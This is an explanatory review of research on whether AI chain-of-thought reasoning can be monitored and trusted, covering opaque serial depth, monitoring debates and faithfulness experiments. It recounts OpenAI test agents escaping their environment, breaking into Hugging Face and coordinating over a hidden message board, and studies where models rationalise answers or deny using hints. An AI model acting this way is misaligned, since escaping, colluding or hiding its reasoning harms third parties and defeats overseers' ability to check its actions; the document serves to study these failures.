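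Tomek Korbak, the paper's first author, also argued in his November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that researchers sometimes overstate how unfaithful chains of thought are. He thinks this happens because they test models on questions easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, so the written reasoning doesn't contribute to the answer. He cited work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Google DeepMind which suggests that faithfulness rises with difficulty. If that holds, tests are most likely to find unfaithful reasoning on questions where the model has the least need to reason in writing.

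The paper left open the riskier of Lanham's two uses, supervising the reasoning process. Developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability (how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the stated reasoning) if such supervision greatly improved a model's alignment. But Korbak and colleagues recommended that companies develop tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding which models to train and release. They made no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought. Users who saw it might report problems, but the company might also feel pressure to make the text look respectable.

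### How much can a model do without writing?

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies the argument about layers by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a system can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. The researchers calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that does the same for any neural network.

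Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a standard for which steps count as interpretable. Roughly, the step has to produce tokens whose meanings come from the model's original training on human text or similar material. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, gives a formula for a standard Transformer with *L* layers, *h* internal values per token and room for *n* tokens:

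depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *h* + log₂ *n* + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. For a network with 100 layers, 8,192 values per token and room for 131,072 tokens, the sum in brackets is 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the depth is about 8,600. This is roughly the number of elementary operations the network can do one after another before it must produce a token. Doubling the number of values per token adds only 400 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

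If the same network could pass its internal values directly to its next run, without turning them into a token, the depth after 1,000 runs would be 8.6 million. The depth would be the same even if the network also wrote a token at every run, because there would still be a long path that avoided the text.

Lanham's idea of using fewer layers would reduce this number. According to Redwood Research, depth has grown little in open models in recent years, and no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Developers have made reasoning longer by letting models write more. This somewhat supports the premise that important reasoning happens in text, at least in published designs.

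The measure does not show whether anyone can understand the text. A model whose chain of thought has become gibberish gets the same depth as one that writes clear English. Redwood chose the measure so that it could be calculated before training begins, so it leaves out most of what training does. Redwood also notes that Astra, OpenAI's latest model at the time, is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors. The cause is unclear. Public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed, but OpenAI has not published the design details that would settle this.

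### Monitoring in 2026

Developers have adopted a version of the filter that Lanham described. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of defence, along with safety training, behavioural tests and automated code review. Lanham also hoped that the monitor could be simpler than the system it watches, and this has held up reasonably well so far. In an early experiment, OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a far more capable reasoning model for cheating. But Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports newer research suggesting that monitors can falter when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong, which is the situation Lanham cared about most.

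A serious failure in July 2026 showed what happens without such a filter. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

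The agents were trying to solve the tasks in the test, and OpenAI calls their actions a byproduct of that. This resembles Wentworth's scenario, but it is easier to monitor because the agents had to reason about breaking into Hugging Face. It was a step in their plan, not damage they did without noticing. The report describes such reasoning at several points, presumably from the agents' own text. In May, for example, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in a shared software store asking for it.

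OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is believable but convenient for OpenAI, which designed the monitor and is judging it on a case it already understands. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to scrutinise its agents' chains of thought, and the tools they use, much more closely.

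In a later article, Fortune (2026) doubted that having AI models monitor each other would be much of a defence. It cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the incident, who said that AI-written analysis of it was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. His observation doesn't fully support Fortune's conclusion, because explaining a long, complicated incident is harder than noticing that an agent is planning a break-in. It does suggest that people shouldn't rely on a monitor's explanation of an incident it has flagged.

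Sharing a readable channel did not stop the agents from coordinating either. The reader who proposed in 2022 that models should check each other in text had also warned that models might plan openly and get away with it because there was too much text for people to read. The agents' notes grew into a message board where they exchanged credentials and tools, much of it in plain text. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not at first realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

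Some warnings reached people. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to a test in which agents were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Lanham's filter would have blocked the action as it raised the alarm, so a mistaken judgment like this one would have delayed a test instead of letting it continue.

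## Why were language-model agents thought safer than agents trained end to end?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left much of their planning in plain English. Before 2022, safety researchers mostly worried about agents that would leave no such record because they would learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training changes its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. Any goals the program develops are stored somewhere in those weights.

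In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. The training reward did not distinguish between opening chests and collecting keys, and in new levels with many keys and few chests, the agents also pursued keys for their own sake. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss this experiment in their 2023 paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They argue that a language-model agent told to open chests would, by contrast, collect only as many keys as it needed, because language models can easily work out that spare keys don't open anything.

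That paper contains the fullest version of the case for language-model agents, but parts of the case are older, and one predates such agents.

### Drexler's services (2019)

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He expected developers to automate one task after another until AI services covered practically everything, including developing new services. In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) describes each service as delivering "bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time". For instance, a translation service, one of Drexler's examples, could become far better than any person at translating and still do only that.

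Drexler thought deep learning was opaque and might remain so, so he relied on controlling components from outside rather than reading their internals. Developers decide how large a component is, what information it receives, what it keeps between tasks and what they train it to do. They can test it alone, reuse it if it works, and have independent systems look for faults in its proposals. Drexler wrote that a component optimised for one job would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A single agent would combine the components' functions, and its test results would be harder to interpret because it might have a reason to deceive the testers.

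This is hard to apply to a language model, because the same network that writes a search query can also write malware. Drexler argued that a system could have broad knowledge and still stick to a narrow task, but then safety depends more on how reliably it sticks to the task than on what it can do.

Drexler also conceded that services capable of building any AI system would make it easier to build the dangerous kind of agent. One later reader thought people would have a strong reason to build such agents, because an agent that can earn money in any way it finds, with hardly any supervision, is enormously valuable to its owner. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written by someone who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important but many of the conclusions doubtful.

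Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. The later argument took its premise about separate, replaceable parts from his report, but the prospect of those parts passing readable sentences to one another came with language models.

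### Inner Monologue and ReAct (2022)

In July 2022, researchers at Google released Inner Monologue, a method for controlling robots. A language model reads a person's instruction and picks the robot's next step. Other programs then report in words whether the step succeeded and which objects are in view, and the model reads these reports before picking the next one. If the robot drops something, the text records the failure and the model can have the robot try again. Separately trained networks move the arm, so the text covers only the choice of steps. The abstract claims that this feedback helped robots complete more instructions, and does not mention interpretability.

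In October 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google released ReAct, which prompts a model with a few examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and their results. They said that people could inspect the reasoning behind an action and distinguish facts the model had looked up from facts it had supplied itself. In a text game about household tasks, a person deleted a false sentence from the agent's thoughts and later added hints, and the agent changed course and finished the task. Yao and colleagues pointed out that this kind of correction is difficult with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because a person can't rewrite its weights, and changing a few of its actions may not affect the rest of its behaviour.

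ReAct also completed a larger share of tasks than agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, by 34 percentage points in the household game and 10 on a simulated shopping site. So on these tasks, developers did not have to give up performance to get readable steps. But the edited game is only one example, and like MIRI's editing test, it can't show what was missing from the thoughts.

### A trip to Lisbon

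Suppose a customer wants a return flight from London to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel, for at most £600 in total. One company trains an agent by trial and error on a simulated booking site, rewarding it for every trip it books within budget. Another runs a language model in a loop and gives it a flight search, a hotel search and a payment form.

| What an overseer wants to know | Agent trained by trial and error | Language-model agent |
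|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Somewhere in the weights | A sentence in the prompt |
| What is the plan? | In the network's internal values, if there is one | A written list of steps |
| What does it remember? | In internal values | Notes in a file |
| How can somebody correct it? | Change the reward and train again | Edit a sentence or replace a tool |
| Where do its habits come from? | Whatever earned a reward in the simulator | Human writing, and any later training |

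A language-model agent's goal is the easiest part to check. A customer booking a flight can see that the prompt gives the right budget, and can lower it to £500 with one edit. An agent trained end to end may never have learned about budgets at all. If its simulator always listed the cheapest flight first, it could earn its reward by taking the first flight, and would start overspending when a real site put an advertisement at the top. But the sentence in the prompt works only because something in the language model's weights makes the model follow instructions, and nobody can read that. The sentence also leaves out preferences, such as the customer's dislike of landing at three in the morning.

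If an agent writes out its plan for booking a trip, a person can step in before it pays. How much the person learns depends on how detailed the plan is. If the plan is "find a flight, choose a hotel, pay", the agent chooses the hotel in a single step, and the text may not explain why it chose that one.

Notes in a file are useful for the same reason. A customer can check a note that says they use a wheelchair. But the agent also has to look up that note at the right moment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent in the town has too many notes to read at once, so the language model scores them for importance and decides which are relevant. An agent like this could have a note about the wheelchair and still book a hotel with stairs. Outsiders can also get text into the file, for example by putting a sentence addressed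 to AI agents on a hotel's web page.

The premise about replaceable parts holds up well, though it applies to both agents. A payment tool written in ordinary code can refuse any total above £600, whatever the model has written, and the first company could put the same limit around its own agent. The language-model agent has an advantage because it can read the tool's reason for refusing and then look for a cheaper hotel. But a company can't fix a fault in the language model itself by swapping a small part, because that model makes nearly all the decisions.

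Finally, a model trained on human writing is likely to follow common-sense constraints that nobody has stated, such as not booking the flight home for the day before the flight out. This is an advantage over an agent trained only on a simulator's rewards. But people also write about claiming student discounts they aren't entitled to, and an agent that is £20 over budget might claim one too.

The language-model agent is much easier to correct in this example, but its text gives the customer less help in finding out why it made a particular choice.

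### Roger's argument of November 2022

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argued in a November 2022 post that language models would plan visibly by default. He compared a single run of the network to human intuition, and a chain of thought to conscious thinking. An adult can easily deceive a group of five-year-olds, he wrote, but would find it extremely hard if the children could read the adult's every thought from the beginning, because they would notice the first thought about escaping their supervision.

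Roger argued that because long calculations have to pass through written tokens, a model's first steps toward hiding its reasoning in innocent-looking text would be readable. The model would have to work out that hiding is useful and then invent a code. Both take many steps, so it would have to write them out before it had a code to hide them in. He thought models would be able to do good alignment research by reasoning in text before they could do all of this planning in a single run of the network. Developers could restart a model whenever it wrote something dangerous, and shut it down if that happened too often.

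The argument has several conditions:

- Training a model only to predict text is enough to bring it to human level when it writes out its reasoning.
- Almost all of the text it learns from contains no hidden messages, so the model has no code to copy.
- A single run of the network stays too weak to plan a deception.
- Developers don't go on to train the model with human ratings, either of its answers or of its reasoning.

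Roger expected such ratings to teach models to hide information in their text. He added that an unrated model could pick up the habit from text that a rated model had written. But OpenAI was already using human ratings to train its InstructGPT models, as Roger mentions. His post therefore defends a kind of model that the leading developers were already moving away from. It is more useful as an argument against that last stage of training than as reassurance about the agents companies were likely to build.

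### The defences of 2023

Roger returned to the subject in 2023 with *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*. It concerns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks. He put forward three hypotheses:

1. These systems will have language models at their core.
2. A single run of such a model can't produce an effective plan to defeat humanity.
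3. The models will solve complex tasks by writing English text.

He gave all this about a 20% chance of being true if AGI arrives before 2030. His main alternative was an agent trained by reinforcement learning that could make advanced plans without writing anything, or by writing in a language of its own. For the second hypothesis, he estimated that networks built before 2030 would have fewer than 2,000 layers. A person needs minutes to devise a complex deception, and he put that time at more than 100,000 steps of one neuron firing after another. He admitted that a trained network might need far fewer steps than a brain.

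Lanham wanted reasoning that was complete and that really caused the answer, but Roger thought both were hard to get and mostly unnecessary. He considered a plan to take over to be the fatal failure. If a model can't make such a plan without writing down at least some of it, it can safely make up its reasons for smaller choices, though these made-up reasons would cause false alarms. This weaker requirement makes the proposal more practical, but it doesn't cover harm that takes little planning.

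Roger's hypotheses also cover more kinds of system than Drexler's services do. In a comment on *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, he said that AI was not heading towards small models trained separately for small, bounded tasks. He described a system that writes 10,000 tokens to decide what to do next, then calls five outside services, runs a script and prompts another model with the results. He thought such systems would be more competitive, but that training the parts together and letting them write at length made hidden coordination possible. He described systems with translucent thoughts as "not safe by default".

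Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were much more confident. They started from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, an AI risk researcher, who had split the danger into stages. He gave a 40% chance that, if AGI arrives, systems that avoid seeking power will be much harder to build than systems that don't. Given that, he gave a 65% chance that some systems will meet situations in which they do seek power, then a 40% chance that this permanently disempowers humanity, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives.

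They argued that language-model agents greatly reduce the first and third figures and moderately reduce the second. They expected the first to fall because developers can state goals in words, and the third because overseers can detect and disable an agent whose written plan involves seizing power. If "greatly" means dividing by ten and "moderately" means halving, the total falls 200-fold, to 0.05%. If the words mean cuts of a half and a quarter, it falls about fivefold, to 1.9%. The reduction given in the paper's introduction is roughly one order of magnitude. The result depends heavily on the size of the cuts, and the paper has no measurements from which to choose them.

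The estimate also covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. Yum objected that an agent that reliably follows instructions is more useful to people who want to do harm. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shared many of these concerns, but that the paper's central claim was about loss of control.

### Readable plans and opaque models

An overseer can read a plan and still miss the harm in it, as Wentworth had argued about side effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an agent that controls a mining submersible and finds an unknown, apparently intelligent form of life that the mining is harming. They accept that the agent might dangerously keep mining, though they think a person might too. They expect the agent to leave understandable reasons for its choice, but the submersible is out of contact with its overseers, so people could read those reasons only after the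 damage was done.

The volume of text makes oversight difficult even when every sentence is clear. Roger thought an overseer would need software that could summarise the exchanges of thousands of running copies of a model, pick out the crucial passages and identify new kinds of behaviour, while missing almost nothing. In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, he considered a system that produces one deceptive plan an hour for ten years and a monitor that misses one plan in a million. The chance that the monitor misses at least one is about 8%. If developers retrain the system after each plan they catch, so that each new plan takes 1% longer to appear than the last, the chance falls below 0.1%. But this requires training against the monitor, which Lanham had warned could push a model to disguise its reasoning.

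The hardest objection is that the language model inside the agent is itself an opaque network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 that develops its own goals and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those goals. They reply that the model is given no information that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could carry out a long scheme only by leaving itself notes, which overseers could read. They also suggest that an older model such as GPT-4 could check the plans, or that developers could keep GPT-4 as the core and improve the agent's memory and tools rather than upgrading the model.

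The reply about notes is good as long as the model can't write them in a secret code. The claim that the model wouldn't know its role was weak even then, since the role is fairly obvious from a prompt containing a list of tools and a request for the next command. A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum version pointed out that Christiano, in his work on amplification, had worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed resource-intensive defences, but the reader saw no similar discussion of language-model agents.

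Developers also went beyond GPT-4. Andresen writes in the January 2026 essay *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* that all the most capable models are now trained to reason in text by default. This partly confirms Roger's third hypothesis. But that training usually rewards the model for its final results, so a current agent belongs in both columns of the table above. Its goal is stated in the prompt and its plan is written out, but it has learned some of its habits by trial and error.

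## Did the written reasoning reflect how the model reached its answer?

A written plan helps an overseer only if it reflects what determines the agent's actions. Researchers trying to explain neural networks faced this problem before anyone prompted a model to think step by step. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They complained that many researchers confused the two.

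Suppose a teacher asks a model which of two essays should win a prize, and mentions that she prefers the second. The model writes that the prize should go to the essay with the best evidence and that the second essay has better evidence, then picks the second. Another day she says she prefers the first. The model writes that the prize should reward originality and that the first essay is more original, then picks the first. The claims about the essays may all be true, and each conclusion follows from the reasons given. But the teacher's remark, which the written reasoning never mentions, decided the answer both times.

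This is rationalisation, a plausible argument for an answer that has some other cause. It can happen even when the model writes the argument before the answer, because the network has already processed the teacher's remark when it starts writing.

| Property | What it means | How somebody can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The text convinces a reader | Ask readers |
| Valid | Each step follows from the ones before it | Examine the logic |
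| Faithful | The text reflects what produced the answer | Change something and see whether the answer changes |

Written reasoning can be faithful to how the model reached its answer and still be wrong. If a model miscopies a number and therefore gives the wrong answer, its written reasoning is invalid but shows where the error came from.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking the explanation against an answer key doesn't help either, since a faithful account of how the model reached a wrong answer will look wrong. They also warned against trusting a system just because its designers call it interpretable.

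They also did not think an explanation had to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is simpler than the process it explains, so it must leave something out, and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and inputs. A few striking failures are therefore enough to show that written reasoning can mislead, but not to estimate how often it does.

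### Explanations written before and after the answer

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, had four large models explain their answers to questions about short texts. In their simplest dataset, each text is a list of facts, such as that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student, and the question is who hangs out with a student. A good explanation repeats the two relevant facts, so software could check whether each explanation was factual (it agreed with the text) and consistent (the answer followed from it).

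In one version of the test the model wrote its explanation before the answer, and in another it wrote the answer first. These are the shares of explanations that were consistent with the answer:

| Model | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 83% |
| InstructGPT | 65% | 95% |
| text-davinci-002 (a later version of GPT-3) | 85% | 96% |

For all four models, the explanation fitted the answer better when it was written after the answer and so couldn't have affected it. One would expect this if a model that can see its answer writes something to support it. A good fit between reasoning and answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning produced the answer. The pattern reversed for InstructGPT on a harder set of questions about several paragraphs, where its explanations were more often consistent when they came first (91% against 82%).

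The inconsistent cases are harder to interpret. In one, InstructGPT correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older. It may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the dates, or it may have answered without using them. Ye and Durrett could not tell which, because they didn't change the dates to see whether the answer changed. They said their notion of consistency was close to plausibility.

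Ye and Durrett worried more about invented facts. When asked about a manga series with 24 volumes, InstructGPT wrote a tidy explanation that gave the number as 64, which was the text's figure for another series. An explanation like this could easily persuade a user to accept a wrong answer, but checking it can also help the user spot the mistake. On the harder questions, the factual accuracy of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer in 80% of cases. Ye and Durrett used rough automatic checks of the explanations to decide how far to trust each answer, which improved accuracy on all three of their datasets. The explanations were useful for catching mistakes even though nobody had shown that they reflected how the model reached its answers.

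### Nonsense in the examples

Two other groups corrupted the worked examples in chain-of-thought prompts. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) used a problem that asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The corrupted version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

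On 800 problems from GSM8K, text-davinci-002 solved 15.4% when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, 48.5% when they included sound reasoning, and 39.5% when they included nonsensical reasoning. Nonsensical reasoning therefore produced about 73% of the improvement that sound reasoning did. The model solved 196 problems with only one of the two kinds of reasoning, 62 of them with the nonsensical kind.

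These results do not show that written reasoning has no effect on the answer, because the nonsense was in the examples and the model did not imitate it. Its own solutions looked like the ones it wrote after good examples, and nearly all those that ended in a right answer used sound steps. The examples seem mainly to have shown the model what kind of text to write, namely steps that start from the numbers in the question and proceed in order. When Wang and colleagues replaced both the numbers and the wording in the examples with unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning.

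Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, got similar results from a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights. They put false statements such as 5 + 3 = 7 into the examples:

| Task | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Reasoning with false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 10.1% | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Working out dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 64.8% |
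| Judging sentences about sport | 71.1% | 93.7% | 46.0% |

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the false statements hardly mattered on most tasks, and that the reasoning in the examples served to "trick" the model into writing sentences that resemble correct answers. The sports task doesn't fit this conclusion well. The model had to decide whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, and the false statements in the examples gave the wrong sport for the athlete or the action. Its accuracy dropped slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. They thought the examples had confused the model about the task. The model may also have learned to name the wrong sport and then based its answer on that, in which case the written step mattered a great deal.

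Neither group edited the model's own reasoning, so their results leave open whether the answer depended on it.

### Building faithfulness into the structure

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) extended selection-inference, a method Creswell had helped develop. In selection-inference, one model call picks facts from a list and another draws a conclusion from them without seeing the question. In the extended version, the selecting model names facts by number and code copies them out, which is another way to keep the model from making facts up. The paper also added a model called the halter, which decides after each step whether it can answer the question yet. When it can, it sees only the latest conclusion and the possible answers, and picks the closest match. If no conclusion is good enough, the system answers "Unknown".

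Creswell and Shanahan used the word "faithful" differently from Jacovi and Goldberg. They called a system's reasoning faithful if its computations mirror the definition of a valid argument. This requires every fact used in a step to come from the given text or an earlier step, and every conclusion to follow from the facts chosen for it. Their design guarantees only where the facts come from. Whether a conclusion follows depends on the model, and they said they couldn't guarantee it.

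Creswell and Shanahan tested the benefits of the structure by removing the facts from a set of true-or-false logic puzzles and leaving only the general rules, so that no proper proof was possible. An ordinary model that they had trained to write a proof and then an answer scored 65% with the facts and 61% without them, so it must have been getting most of its answers from some clue in the rules. Their own system fell from 78% to 30%, mainly because it answered "Unknown" in 70% of cases without the facts.

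They also tested both systems on school science questions paired with facts from a different question. The ordinary model got 30% right and their system got 9%. The 30% is weak evidence of cheating, since guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

By the end of 2022, there was good evidence that a structured system could make its answers depend on its written steps, at least when someone supplied all the relevant facts. The individual model calls inside the system were still as opaque as before. For ordinary chain of thought, which most people used, the evidence on whether answers depended on the written steps was mostly indirect.

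### Changing the prompt

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for hidden influences on models' answers. They added something to the prompt that should make no difference, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and compared the model's answers with and without it. Nothing else changed, so if the model gave the suggested answer more often, the suggestion was the cause. If the suggestion doesn't appear in the written reasoning, the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

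*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) describes models that argued for answers influenced by a suggestion, and for answers biased against certain demographic groups, without mentioning these influences. The arguments may still have been plausible.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic repeated this kind of test on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. Misleading prompts lowered its accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when it used a chain of thought and by 10.5 points when it saw examples and answered directly. Written reasoning did not protect the model from the suggestion, and an overseer could not tell from the reasoning that the model had been misled.

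This test can prove that the text omits a cause only if the researchers thought to test for that cause. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the text affected the answer. In the essay example, the words about evidence might have helped settle the answer even though the teacher's remark prompted them.

### Changing the reasoning

To find out whether the text itself has an effect, someone has to change the text. Lanham had proposed such tests in 2022. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran them on a model with 175 billion weights that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. Then they interfered in four ways:

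- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If it already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences didn't determine that answer.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model continue from there. If the answer changes, the model was probably not ignoring the text.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths. If dots help as much as words, the model only needed more computation, and the words may hide how it used it.
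- They had a model reword the start of the reasoning, and again let the original model continue. If accuracy drops although the meaning is the same, the wording may carry a hidden code.

Each test changes only the text between the question and the answer, keeping the question and the model's weights the same, so a change in the answer shows that the text matters. In one example, the model had to find the percentage of people who own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. It multiplied the two numbers and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. When a mistake inserted into the reasoning changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

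For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues calculated a score that is 0 if the interference never changes the answer and rises the more often it does:

| Questions | Score for cutting short | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
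| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the last three sets it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model nearly always gave the same answer it would have given without writing any reasoning. An overseer who read one of those explanations would learn little about how the model reached its answer.

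The reasoning could also change an answer without improving it. On the logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one point, yet the score for cutting the reasoning short was the second highest. A developer therefore can't use a gain in accuracy as a sign of faithfulness.

The other tests were more encouraging. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight sets, and rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same. This model apparently wasn't doing hidden computation while it wrote, or encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

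The model relied on its text for algebra but not for school science. Lanham and colleagues suspected that this was because it couldn't do the algebra without writing out the steps. When they compared models of different sizes, larger models wrote less faithful reasoning on most tasks, and on addition problems the reasoning was less faithful when the sums were easier. Both results fit this explanation. They weigh against the hope that oversight would get easier as models improved, though more capable models will also take on harder tasks, which may again be too long to do without writing.

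### What an unchanged answer means

If editing the reasoning changes the answer, the text had an effect, but an unchanged answer is more ambiguous because the model may have silently corrected an inserted mistake. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so some may not have been mistakes. Also, if two sentences both contain the result that the model needs, a researcher can delete either one without changing the answer.

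Written reasoning can accurately describe how a model reached its answer even if the text had no effect on that answer. A person who knows at once that 6 × 7 is 42 can still correctly explain why, and a network might internally follow the steps its text describes. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged this, and argued only that there is no strong reason to believe reasoning is faithful if it doesn't affect the answer.

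Later researchers made the measurement finer by looking at probabilities. *LIFT* (2025) defines the effect of a step and everything after it as

log *p*(answer | question, all steps) − log *p*(answer | question, only the steps before it)

If the model gives its answer a 90% probability after the full reasoning and 30% after the first two steps, the rest of the reasoning has an effect of log 3, or about 1.1. This measure can show an effect even when the answer would have been the same either way, because the model may have become more certain of it. Cutting text off also avoids the odd sentences that inserted mistakes can produce.

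### Does splitting the question help, as Ought claimed?

Ought had told Lanham that giving each step its own context would make the written reasoning complete and ensure that it produced the conclusion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a version of this. In their factored decomposition, the model writes a list of subquestions and answers each one in a separate call that doesn't include the original question. It puts these answers into the remaining subquestions and repeats the process until it has enough information. A final call includes the original question and all the subquestions with their answers.

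They compared this with a chain of thought and with a halfway method, in which the model writes subquestions and answers in a single response. The test used 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four sets:

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one response | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Effect of cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
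| Effect of adding mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The last row supports Ought most clearly. A call that answers a subquestion can't be influenced by a suggestion left out of its prompt. When the model answered the subquestions in one response, it had no such protection and was misled more than with an ordinary chain of thought. The protection depended on answering the subquestions without access to the rest of the prompt.

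Ought had wanted results at least as good as those of end-to-end training, but here separate calls scored only 2.1 points more than examples with direct answers, while a chain of thought scored 6.3 points more. Separate calls also didn't force the model to use the written steps. The last call still includes the original question, with any misleading suggestion, and the model can ignore any of the subanswers. The model that writes the subquestions is also given the suggestion, and might carry it into their wording. Creswell and Shanahan's halter is stricter, because it picks the answer without being given the question.

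All four sets were multiple-choice questions, most of which the model could answer directly. They are very different from the policy questions and forecasts that Ought had in mind, which may have no short list of possible answers and whose subquestions are harder to state without context.

### Reasoning models and the hints they use

Researchers have since tested reasoning models by asking a question with and without a planted hint, such as a note that the answer is C. If a model changes its answer from B to C with the hint, it almost certainly used the hint, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues as evidence that these models' chains of thought often fail to reflect how they reach their answers. According to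 *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some models that had used a hint wrote that they didn't see any hint in the question.

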